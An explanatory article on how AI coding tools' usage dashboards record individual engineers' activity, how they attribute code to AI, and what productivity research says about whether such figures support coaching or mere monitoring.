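# Productivity dashboards for engineers who use AI: coaching or monitoring

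## What do the dashboards record about an engineer?

Software engineers write programs as text, called code. A team keeps its code in a shared repository, where a system called Git records every change. To change the program, an engineer edits a copy, saves the edits in batches called commits, and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. A merged pull request is about the closest thing to a finished piece of work that a computer can count, so measures of engineers' output rely heavily on it.

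AI tools now write a good part of the code. The older kind, the coding assistant, suggests the next few words or lines as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts them with one key press. The newer kind, the coding agent, takes an instruction in plain English ("the login page rejects long passwords, find out why and fix it"), reads the files it needs, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Four well-known products are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic; Cursor, a code editor with an assistant and agents built in; GitHub Copilot, from the company that hosts many of the world's repositories; and Codex, from OpenAI.

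A session is one continuous stretch of work with an agent, which the engineer steers by sending messages, or prompts. The AI model reads and writes in tokens, small units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Vendors usually bill by the token, so a record of how much an engineer used the tool is also a record of what that use cost. The acceptance rate is the share of the tool's proposed file changes that the engineer accepts. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API*, an engineer who accepted 45 edits and rejected 5 has an acceptance rate of 90 percent.

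Usage data are the records that an AI coding tool keeps of a person's activity, including sessions, messages, tokens, accepted code and cost. A usage dashboard displays them for a person, a team or a company, often beside delivery figures such as merged pull requests. Employers use the data in two broad ways. Coaching means using a person's data to help that person improve, with no reward or penalty attached, while monitoring means using the same data to rank, appraise, pressure or discipline people.

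Customers may want data about individual engineers for both coaching and monitoring. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, sells an AI tool called Duo, and its public design issue *UX* records what customers wanted to see about their engineers. They asked whether certain individuals were struggling with the AI features, so that somebody could reach out to them, and whether certain individuals' performance had changed. GitLab's designers argued against showing individual metrics at all, partly because managers might use them for performance evaluation. The vendors of the four products above mostly do supply figures by name.

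An engineer's data can reach the employer in three ways. The AI tool's vendor shows some of it in its own analytics. Outside platforms import the vendor's counts and combine them with delivery data. A company can also collect the raw telemetry itself, which consists of event records that the tool produces as it runs and can include the text of prompts.

### The vendors' own analytics

Vendors change these displays every few months. In late 2026 they stood as follows.

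For companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic shows the lines of Claude Code's output that engineers accepted, the acceptance rate, and daily active users and sessions. A company that also connects its GitHub account gets each person's merged pull requests and lines of code, with and without Claude Code. A leaderboard shows the top ten people by either measure, and customers can export the figures for everyone. Anthropic suggests using the leaderboard to find colleagues who can share prompting techniques, and its *Claude Code usage analytics* also advises customers to look for team members who might need support. The "PRs per user" chart is easy to misread as a figure about individuals, but it shows a team average, calculated by dividing the day's merged pull requests by the day's active users.

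Companies that pay through Anthropic's developer console can get more detailed data through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Anthropic specifies that the data for each person and day includes an email address, the number of sessions, lines added and removed, commits, pull requests, accepted and rejected edits for each editing tool, and tokens and estimated cost for each AI model. In Anthropic's sample record, an engineer runs 5 sessions in a day, adds 1,543 lines, removes 892, and makes 12 commits and 2 pull requests, at an estimated cost of $1.13. The console's table of members covers only the current month, but the API data has no specified deletion period, so the record of a slow week in March could still be available in December.

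Cursor also has a leaderboard, and according to its *Usage Analytics* everyone on the team can open it. It lists the top ten users with their favourite model, the number of chat messages they sent, the suggestions they accepted while typing, and the agent-written lines they accepted. A separate Compare view shows individual engineers side by side.

Cursor also classifies what people use the tool for. Its Conversation Insights feature, on by default for Enterprise customers, labels each agent session by category, work type, complexity and specificity. There are twelve categories, including debugging, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), testing, documentation and learning. The work type is maintenance, bug fixing or new features. Complexity measures how hard the task was, and specificity measures how specific the prompts were. Specificity comes closest of anything on the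 four vendors' dashboards to a grade for how a person works with the AI, but Cursor's description gives no scale or criteria for it. The classification runs on the engineer's own machine, and Cursor promises that its default classifiers send no sensitive data out. Enterprise customers can add their own categories for the whole organisation or a single team, but the promise as worded covers only the default ones.

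GitHub sorts people into groups, while Cursor and Anthropic rank them. Since May 2026, GitHub's metrics have assigned each Copilot user to an adoption phase based on their use over the past 28 days, updated daily (*Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption*, 2026). To count as engaged, a person must have used Copilot on at least two of those days. Phase 1, "code first", covers people who use code completion or the agent mode inside their editor. Phase 2, "agent first", covers people who use one of GitHub's own agent products, such as its cloud agent or its automatic code reviewer. Phase 3 covers people who use several agents or the separate Copilot app. Phase 0 covers everyone else, which would include an engineer who used Copilot heavily but only on one day.

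GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* describes a screen with a card for each phase, showing the average number of pull requests each person merges in a month, the average lines of code per person per day, and the typical time a pull request takes to merge. Another card covers "passive" people, who hold a licence but do not use it. An "adoption multiplier" compares the output and speed of engaged users with those of the passive group, and the dashboard recommends steps for moving more people into the higher phases. GitHub treats a later phase as progress, and its announcement describes users who "graduate" from one to the next. The cards do not name anyone, but the per-user reports that GitHub supplies for export list each person's login name, credits consumed, features used and phase, so a manager can still identify individuals. GitHub explains that most of the figures come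 from telemetry in the engineer's editor, so an engineer who has switched it off can look less active than they are.

OpenAI provides usage counts and session content through separate interfaces. Its Analytics API, described in OpenAI's *Governance*, returns daily or weekly counts of threads (sessions), turns (messages), credits and tokens for up to the past 90 days. It reports these per person by default but can return workspace totals instead. The Compliance API exports activity logs for security investigations and audits. The logs contain engineers' prompts and Codex's responses, along with the user, time and model, and OpenAI retains them for up to 30 days. Administrators can also use a dashboard with a table that ranks users by credits, threads, turns, tokens or "current streak", presumably the number of consecutive days of Codex use.

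OpenAI leaves lines of code out of its compliance logs because they are "a bit of a noisy proxy for productivity" and can encourage the wrong behaviour. It also leaves out acceptance rates, which are near 100 percent because users usually accept a change first. Yet according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the company added accepted lines of code to its administrators' console on 21 May 2026, in the same update as a user leaderboard. It made the leaderboards exportable on 18 June and added leaderboards for groups on 23 July. Customers had asked for some of this. In OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026), a co-founder of the drone-delivery company Zipline recalls requesting analytics to find and train people who had not yet started using Codex.

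Engineers can also see their own data through OpenAI's Personal Analytics plugin, released in August 2026. They can ask in plain language about the models they use, their task types, accepted code and credits, and can request suggestions. They cannot see colleagues' individual records. The plugin also uses trends across the workspace, but only for categories with at least five active users, according to OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop*, presumably to prevent anyone from working out an individual's figures from a small group.

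### Who sees a colleague's figures

The default differs by product, and in Anthropic's case by how the company pays.

| Product | Who sees everyone's named figures | What an engineer without an administrator's role sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Team and Enterprise plans | Owners, and on Enterprise plans also Admins | No access to the dashboard |
| Claude Code, developer console | Admin, Billing and Developer roles, among others | With the Developer role, every member's monthly spend and accepted lines |
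| Cursor | Team administrators | Their own data and the team leaderboard |
| GitHub Copilot | Enterprise administrators and organisation owners with access to the metrics | No access to the impact dashboard |
| OpenAI Codex | Workspace owners, administrators and analytics viewers | Their own activity, where the workspace offers it |

Cursor and the Anthropic console are the two places where engineers can see each other's numbers by default. In the console, this seems to be a side effect of permissions, because the Developer role can view usage, and the usage view includes a table of members.

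OpenAI changed its defaults several times in 2026. On 20 August it announced that ordinary members could see analytics for their own activity. On 11 September it let workspace owners and administrators appoint group managers and give them their group's analytics, which brings the figures closer to an engineer's direct boss. From 22 October, members could share a profile showing their activity, but not conversation titles or content, with coworkers if the workspace owner allowed such profiles. An owner can also use a custom role to give someone access to Codex analytics without making that person an administrator, according to OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console*. When GitHub's Copilot metrics dashboard entered public preview in October 2025, an enterprise administrator had to enable it before administrators and billing managers could see anything (*Copilot usage metrics dashboard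 and API in public preview*, 2025). Engineers who want to know who can see their figures have to ask their own company, because access depends on its settings as well as the vendor's defaults.

### How a dashboard decides that the AI wrote a line

Sessions and tokens are simple to count, because they pass through the vendor's systems. Authorship is harder. Once code sits in a repository, a line that an agent wrote looks like any other line, so the vendor has to reconstruct where it came from. Anthropic publishes its rules in some detail. When someone merges a pull request, Claude Code's analytics take these steps:

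1. They extract the lines that the pull request added, and drop files that people do not write by hand, such as generated code, build output, recorded test data and the lock files in which software lists its exact components. They also drop any line longer than 1,000 characters.
2. They look for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. For a pull request merged on 30 June, that means sessions from 9 June to 2 July.
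3. They level out trivial differences on both sides by trimming spaces, standardising quotation marks and turning everything into lower case. Then they compare the lines in the pull request with what Claude Code produced in those sessions.
4. They total the matching lines and all the lines. Only "effective" lines count towards the AI's contribution, which means lines of more than three characters that hold something besides brackets or punctuation.

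Code does not count as the AI's if the engineer changed it by more than 20 percent. Anthropic gives no formula for this difference. If it is the share of characters changed, a 50-character line still counts as Claude Code's after the engineer changes 5 characters, but counts as the engineer's after 15.

Suppose an engineer's pull request adds 130 lines. Forty are blank lines, lone brackets and lock file entries, which leaves 90 effective lines. Claude Code wrote 60 of these and the engineer typed the other 30. Before the merge, the engineer substantially rewrote 15 of Claude Code's lines, so they no longer match its output. Claude Code therefore gets credit for 45 of the 90 lines, or 50 percent, although it drafted two thirds of them.

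If the engineer had also accepted 40 other lines from Claude Code earlier that week, disliked the approach, and deleted them, the dashboard's "lines of code accepted" would be 100, since that figure ignores later deletions. "Lines of code with CC" would be 45. The count of pull requests with Claude Code would go up by one, as it would have if only a single line had matched. All three figures would be correct by their own definitions, and they would describe the same few days of work.

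Anthropic says its contribution figures are deliberately conservative and underestimate the tool's real effect. That is sensible for a company total, but the size of the undercount varies between engineers. An engineer who carefully reworks the tool's drafts gets a lower AI share than a colleague who merges them unchanged, and an engineer whose pull request waits four weeks for review can lose the credit altogether because the sessions fall outside the matching window. The matching covers repositories on github.com but not those on a company's own GitHub server. It is also unavailable to organisations that have Anthropic retain no data, presumably because it needs a stored copy of what Claude Code wrote.

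Cursor does the comparison on the engineer's machine, where it logs a signature, a kind of fingerprint, for every line its AI suggests. When the engineer later makes a commit, Cursor checks the signatures of the committed lines against the log and marks the matches as AI-written. The signatures stay on the machine, and Cursor stores only the line counts. This is more private than Anthropic's method, but it has some weaknesses. Many teams run a program that automatically reformats code, which can invalidate the signatures, whereas Anthropic's levelling step would ignore a change in spacing. To be matched, commits made with Cursor's command-line tool have to happen on the computer where the engineer wrote the code. Cursor counts every line it cannot match as "Other", whether the engineer typed it by hand or a rival's AI wrote it.

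The two companies also measure code at different points. Cursor measures it when it is committed and counts both added and deleted lines, while Anthropic measures it when it is merged, after colleagues have reviewed it, and counts only added lines. A figure of "50 percent AI" from Cursor is therefore not directly comparable with the same figure from Anthropic. Cursor also gives Enterprise customers data on individual commits, through an interface that its *AI Code Tracking API* labels as alpha, meaning that its fields may still change.

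A newer method avoids the reconstruction by having the agent record authorship as it writes. Git AI, which its makers say is now part of OpenAI, attaches that record to each line, and they say the record survives when engineers rearrange, combine or copy commits. A diagram on their product page shows 12,000 lines generated, 4,200 of them committed, 2,400 merged, and 1,000 still in place 30 days later. The vendor chose these figures to sell the tracking, but they give an idea of how much a count of AI code can vary with the stage at which someone takes it.

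### Outside platforms and raw telemetry

Companies that use several AI tools, or want to know whether usage goes together with faster delivery, often send the vendors' data to another platform, such as Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog's *OpenAI Codex* describes a connection that imports each engineer's threads, turns, credits, tokens and attributed lines of code once a day. Managers can then split standard delivery measures by how much people engage with Codex. These measures include how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, and how many changes cause a failure.

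An optional setting in the same connection imports a record of each Codex turn every hour, with the user's email address where available, the estimated cost, the duration, and a label for the kind of work. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI offers a similar classification only in aggregate, and it stresses in *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* that this view exposes no user-level activity. Once an employer turns on the Codex setting, the label and the email address can appear in the same record. The engineer's screen may show no sign that the setting is on.

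DX, a platform for measuring engineering work, imports Codex data per user and per day, as does 15Five, a company known for software that managers use in performance reviews. 15Five's *Codex Integration* promises that the company will never read prompts, generated code or conversations, and says the features for interpreting the data are still to come. For now, 15Five's product receives only daily usage counts, but the company's role in performance reviews is reason enough to ask how those counts will be used.

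The least processed data come from telemetry that a company collects itself. Claude Code can send its event records directly to the customer's own systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard. This works on any plan, and Anthropic recommends it to customers who want to follow usage in real time instead of in daily totals. A company that only wants totals doesn't need raw records. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, a practitioner's guide, that OpenAI's Analytics API supplies these numbers for Codex, so companies don't have to parse data files or use third-party tools.

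A usage count shows a manager that someone sent 40 messages on Tuesday. A log with prompt text can show that the person asked the same question six times, did not understand the payment system, or complained to the AI about the manager. The log is more useful for teaching someone to prompt well, but it is also far more intrusive. A company that collects its own usage data has to decide whether to remove names, prompt text or other details before anyone looks at the data.

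## Do usage figures show how well an engineer works with AI?

Usage figures mostly show how much an engineer uses AI. Researchers have no agreed test of skill with AI tools, so they compare usage figures with output, usually commits or merged pull requests. The two are only loosely related, and every figure also changes for reasons unrelated to skill.

### Tokens

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. Engineers made about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens. The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use took 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th percentile. Differences between individuals accounted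 for 79 percent of the variation in weekly token use, and mostly the same people were the heaviest users throughout.

Most of these tokens are context. The AI model keeps no memory between calls, so the tool resends the conversation and the relevant files each time. The typical call at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back. A long session therefore gets expensive even if the engineer types very little.

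Token use also depends on the model, the programming language and the person's role. When a new model came out during the study, weeks on it took about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu, Anderson and Guha ran five models on equally difficult problems in four languages, and token use varied substantially between languages. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many. That gap presumably reflects differences in their work rather than in their skill at prompting.

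OpenAI calls tokens per user a proxy for depth of use. According to OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, message volume explains only 36 percent of the gap in AI use between its heaviest-using customers and typical ones, so rankings by messages and by tokens can put different people at the top.

Suppose that Marta and Owen each use 2.1 million tokens in one day. For simplicity, assume that each message adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation, including the agent's reply and the files it opens, and that the agent rereads the whole conversation each time. Marta tells the agent to "fix the checkout bug" without including the error message, then spends the day correcting the agent in a single session. Her first message uses 10,000 tokens, her second 20,000 and her twentieth 200,000, for a total of 2.1 million. She throws most of the code away.

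Owen splits his work into ten small tasks. He opens a new session for each and gives the agent a short description, the names of the relevant files and a test that the code must pass. Each task takes six messages, which use 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 60,000 tokens, or 210,000 in total. The ten tasks together also use 2.1 million tokens, and Owen merges eight of them.

Marta and Owen are tied on a token leaderboard. Marta had one session and Owen had ten, but session counts do not reliably show who works better with AI either. An expert who spent the day tracing a rare crash in one long session would leave much the same record as Marta, and Owen's record would look the same if his ten tasks had been trivial.

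Dividing tokens by commits does not give a reliable measure of how well an engineer works with AI. Agarwal and colleagues compared odd and even weeks and found that only 17 of the 34 engineers in the top tenth for tokens per commit in the odd weeks were also in the top tenth in the even weeks. The ratio also improves in any busy week, because tokens rise much more slowly than commits.

### Days of use, acceptance rate and AI share

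*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of Microsoft engineers, describes the number of days per week with any Copilot use as largely a proxy for days spent coding. A part-time engineer, or a team lead with three days of meetings, will score low however well they use the tool. The figure is better suited to measuring adoption across a company. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, because a new model that uses more tokens does not raise that share.

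Acceptance rate has stronger evidence behind it. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier study of students and professionals in which acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive people felt than any other Copilot figure tested. But that finding concerns perceived productivity and dates from when Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted a lot before, in projects with high past acceptance, and on older versions of the code editor. Habit and setting therefore affect the rate, and a rate of 95 percent could belong to an engineer who asks for exactly the right thing or to one who accepts suggestions without reading them.

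Executives like to quote the share of code written by AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) collects some of these figures, including Google's 75 percent of new code in 2026 and Microsoft's 20 to 30 percent for some projects in April 2025. For an individual, the share shows how the code was produced, and it falls when the engineer reworks the agent's drafts. An engineer who spends all morning using the agent to find the cause of a bug, then types the four-line fix by hand, scores zero. Using agents for work other than coding is common. In a JetBrains survey that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, technical staff reported doing so in 89 percent of their evaluations, for tasks including data analysis, brainstorming, research and planning.

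### Merged pull requests and the order to double them

Merged pull requests at least count finished work, but they vary greatly in size, and an engineer can split one change into three. The count also leaves out some work entirely. An operations engineer who spends the night restoring a failed service, or a senior engineer who talks a team out of a bad design, may merge nothing that week. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that up to 40 percent of token use at JetBrains did not vary with the week's commits. The estimate was 50 percent for engineers who test software and 59 percent for interns.

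Merged pull requests were nevertheless the measure of productivity in the most detailed study of an AI mandate to date. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer (CTO) emailed the engineering organisation and set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. The company did not limit token use. The researchers obtained its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024, before most of the developers used AI, to April 2026.

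The researchers compared each developer's monthly output with their own output before adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They did not compare users with non-users directly because the early adopters had been far more productive even before they adopted. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting with AI, a rise of 50 percent, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10 percent, the estimated gain from AI is about 36 percent (1.5 divided by 1.1 is about 1.36).

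Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. The company achieved the doubling it wanted in the tenth month, but output changed very little at the date of the mandate. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, to 1.46 times the old level in the researchers' main estimate. All developers shared the rest of the increase in early 2026, whether or not they used the tools in the logs. It could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

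The lower end is less certain than it sounds. The researchers also estimated the effect of adoption as a single step, without the later growth, and found a gain of about 42 percent. When they compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the gain shrank to between 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. They argue that these stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

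The researchers also checked whether people had just cut their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, which is too small to be sure of. An engineer who maintains old code can therefore look like a poor user of AI.

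The AI share of code was a bad guide to output or cost. The share of pull requests that the company labelled AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90 percent, while output roughly doubled. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Much of the extra work landed on reviewers. The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but its pool of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human review comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. None of this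 shows up in a count of merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent the month carefully reviewing other people's AI code would look less productive.

The merge rate stayed about the same and the share of changes later reversed fell slightly. These coarse measures of quality can miss defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covered a single company with unlimited budgets, lots of new code and enthusiastic leaders, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on what an average firm should expect. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, but chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it.

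### Comparing people and following one person

The heaviest quarter of users at that company roughly tripled their output, while average users gained 5 to 26 percent and light users gained nothing. These figures don't show that light users should use AI more. They would look the same if heavy use caused high output, if productive people had more work to hand to an agent, or if a third factor, such as a big feature to build on a modern codebase, raised both.

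A leaderboard compares engineers with each other, so it can link heavy AI use to high output even when use makes no difference to anyone's output. Suppose one engineer merges 12 pull requests every week, whether she sends the agent 20 messages or 200, and a colleague merges 6 every week and never sends more than 20. The heavier user merges more, but neither engineer's output changes with use. Following one person over time removes the effect of whatever stays constant about that person, such as ability, role and team, but not the effect of what changes from week to week. For example, a deadline can make someone use more AI and merge more code in the same week.

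Heilman and colleagues also tried to account for busy weeks. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's own weeks, holding constant the hours spent coding and browsing. Engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it. The gain was nearly as large, 39.4 percent, in weeks of moderate use.

The researchers then checked for other explanations. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams, which should not produce code, was not associated with more pull requests. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted how much their teammates completed, so a shared deadline was an unlikely explanation. These are good tests, but the researchers acknowledge that an engineer who has easier tasks or more enthusiasm in some weeks could still produce the same pattern. An average over 16,000 people is also a poor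 guide to any one of them. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly commits were typically double or half that person's own average, so a manager who sees output double in the week after a training session may be seeing normal variation.

### What engineers feel and what researchers measure

A company could instead ask its engineers whether AI makes them faster. The best-known evidence against relying on their answers is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed that it had cut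 it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The trial also casts doubt on acceptance rates, because developers often had to make major edits to AI code they had accepted.

The exact figure depends on how the data are averaged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that "19 percent slower" and "24 percent more hours" both fit. With a method better suited to so few developers, the range of uncertainty for the 19 percent figure just included zero.

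The slowdown is out of date, because it was measured with the tools of February to June 2025 and AI agents have improved greatly since. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025, in which ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both ranges of uncertainty included zero. Many developers did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them by hand. The experiment therefore lost the tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR regards its result as weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is likely larger.

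The finding that people misjudge their gains from AI has held up better, though the error can go either way. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one, in which people who used Copilot finished a small programming exercise 56 percent faster but guessed about 35 percent. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains. The median estimates were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about its trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and judged that both had overstated them.

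METR's distinction between speed and value also applies to more sophisticated measures of output. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request in OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. This method keeps a one-line fix from counting as much as a new subsystem, but it still overstates the gain if people use AI to build things in an hour that nobody would have spent a week on.

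AI's productivity gains appear real but modest, and they depend on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies published up to 2025. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's results spread. A gain of that size would put a typical AI user ahead of about 63 percent of people working without AI. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not clearly different from zero. Only three of the studies took place in companies, and most of the 14 predate today's agents, so the pooled figure is a poor forecast for 2026. The differences between settings are still a good reason not to apply a vendor's laboratory result to a particular team.

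The choice of measure also matters. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, with a typical paper using about five. Results based on people's perceptions were positive 71 percent of the time, against 55 percent for objective measures. Of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, only 15 discussed any outside factor that might explain the result, such as experience or task difficulty. Dashboards have the same weakness, since they usually show counts without these factors.

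### Signals that point to something teachable

Some of the raw data is more useful than the totals because it points to a habit that an engineer could change. Engineers do seem able to learn to use AI better. At the company with the doubling mandate, output kept rising with accumulated use, although productive developers also accumulate use faster. In the review by Wittig and colleagues, the few studies that considered prior experience with the tools mostly found that it helped.

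**Repeated retries** have the most direct evidence. Wu, Anderson and Guha found that agents repeatedly wrote code in less familiar languages that would not compile, and kept revising solutions that already passed. Agarwal and colleagues cite other tests in which failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to retry loops and reopening the same files. The agents in these studies worked alone on set problems, so a loop in an engineer's log may come from the model rather than the engineer, but the engineer can still learn to notice it and step in.

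Usage logs can also point to **missing or excessive context**. Repeated file views suggest that the agent is searching for something the engineer could have named. Very long sessions suggest that the agent is still carrying old material in its context. In the JetBrains data, 31 percent of calls fell in sessions longer than two hours during weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits would predict, compared with 18 percent in the same engineers' other weeks. This is a correlation and may only reflect harder work. Trimming context carelessly can also raise the bill. In one experiment that Agarwal and colleagues cite, removing 38 percent of the tokens from tool output raised it by nearly 7 percent, because the agent spent extra turns finding out what was missing.

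Coaches would most naturally want to fix **vague prompts**, but there is little evidence about them. In the JetBrains survey, 21 percent of the 67 usable answers about what people lost time on named prompting, managing context or steering the agent. This shows that some engineers find these tasks a chore, but not that a particular engineer's prompts are vague or that clearer ones would save time. Cursor's specificity label is meant to detect vague prompts, but its criteria aren't published, so nobody outside the company can check it.

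**An unsuitable model** is easy to spot because the logs usually record which model was used. JetBrains found that a newer model used 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits, which is a reason to discuss cost. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending routine work to cheaper models before limiting anyone's use. The JetBrains finding doesn't show that the expensive model was the wrong choice for a hard task, because commit counts don't measure difficulty or quality.

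**Unused features** have the weakest support as a sign that an engineer works poorly with AI. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 21 percent of active users at the tenth of its business customers with the heaviest AI use turn to Plugins, which are add-ons that extend what the AI can do, each week, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. But OpenAI picked the leading firms by how much they use AI, so they would be expected to use more of its features too. OpenAI also has an interest in promoting the features because it sells them. An engineer who doesn't use a feature might benefit from a demonstration, or might have tried it once and correctly decided it was no use for the job.

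## How do managers turn usage data into coaching?

A retry loop in the logs or an odd figure on a chart gives a manager a reason to talk to an engineer. UKG, which sells software to human resources departments, has built a dashboard for these conversations. According to Fortune (2026), the company's own employees have launched 387 AI tools and more than 12,000 agents.

Thomas Newton, a vice president of engineering at UKG, explains the dashboard in *UKG's system for driving effective AI use*, an article in the Engineering Enablement newsletter. DX, the measurement platform that publishes the newsletter, has a blunter version with the same title on its own website.

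### UKG's dashboard

Each dot on UKG's chart is one person. The horizontal axis shows how many days that person used AI in a 30-day window, with the dividing line at 15. The vertical axis shows TrueThroughput, a DX metric that uses an AI model to rate the complexity of each piece of work, so a large change counts for more than a quick fix. The size of the dot shows the person's AI spending. A manager can start with the whole organisation and narrow the view to their direct reports.

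The two axes make four zones. The newsletter gives them friendly names, while the website describes them by position.

| Zone | Days of AI use | Throughput | Newsletter's description | Website's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Under 15 | Low | Teams are finding out what AI might solve | The area most teams are working to leave |
| Learning | Over 15 | Low | Expected for two to three months | Learning, experiments, or work that the metric misses |
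| Efficient | Under 15 | High | Some roles and workflows do not need AI | A high performer who has not yet adopted AI |
| Amplified | Over 15 | High | Shows which uses of AI have real impact | The target state |

A manager who reads the newsletter's description of the Efficient zone might leave a productive engineer alone, while one who reads the website's would try to get the same engineer to use more AI. Newton's account of what managers did is closer to the website's description. At first they often asked, "How do we get you from left to right?" Later they talked more about where AI was helping and where it was not.

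The 15-day line is also harder to cross than it looks, because thirty days contain only about 21 working days. An engineer who works three days a week has about 13, so they stay on the left of the chart even if they use AI every day they work. A full-time colleague who took two weeks' holiday would stay there too.

Suppose Ruth, an engineer at such a company, used an AI agent on 20 of the past 30 days, but her throughput is the same as it was three months ago. Her dot is in the Learning zone, and it is large because she spends more than most of her team. Newton advises managers in this position to ask what the engineer is working on rather than question the spending. The manager's next step depends on the answer.

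Ruth may say that she switched from code completion to agents six weeks ago and is still working out what to hand over. UKG expects this adjustment period, so the manager can ask which tasks went well and look again in a month. Or she may have spent the month on live outages, using AI to search for similar past incidents. Newton calls this work "enormously productive" and acknowledges that it never ends up in a pull request. In that case the metric is wrong for Ruth's job and she doesn't need coaching.

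Newton doesn't discuss two other plausible answers. One is that Ruth spends much of her time reviewing other people's AI-written code. Sev (2026), who managed a team that had used AI tools for about seven months, describes this problem in *More Code, More Chaos*. The team had more pull requests to review, on more topics, and engineers kept switching between them without knowing the background. Sev had found no solution to most of the team's problems with AI. If this is Ruth's situation, better prompting would not help her much, but dividing the reviews differently might.

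The other possibility is that the agent keeps looping without making progress and Ruth ends up rewriting its code by hand. In that case, the manager may have found a habit to work on. The dashboard helps a manager decide whom to talk to, but Newton's account doesn't cover how to teach someone to use an agent better, so that has to come from elsewhere.

Newton says that UKG's bottom-left zone was crowded at first, because a large part of the engineering organisation had not touched AI tools, and that it was nearly empty within four months. But the evidence Newton gives is that less than 1 percent of the organisation remained in the "low-AI, high-throughput zone", which is the top-left one. It is therefore unclear whether Exploring, Efficient or both emptied. A nearly empty Efficient zone also seems hard to reconcile with the statement that some roles don't need AI. Perhaps almost everyone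 found AI useful, or perhaps people used it on more days because their managers kept asking them to.

Newton also says that senior and principal engineers had the biggest gains in throughput, about 20 to 30 percent above those of other roles, and that managers and directors started writing code again. Newton doesn't say how much anyone's throughput rose, and describes no comparison group. All of this is UKG's own account. DX, which published it, sells the throughput metric and presents UKG as a DX success story.

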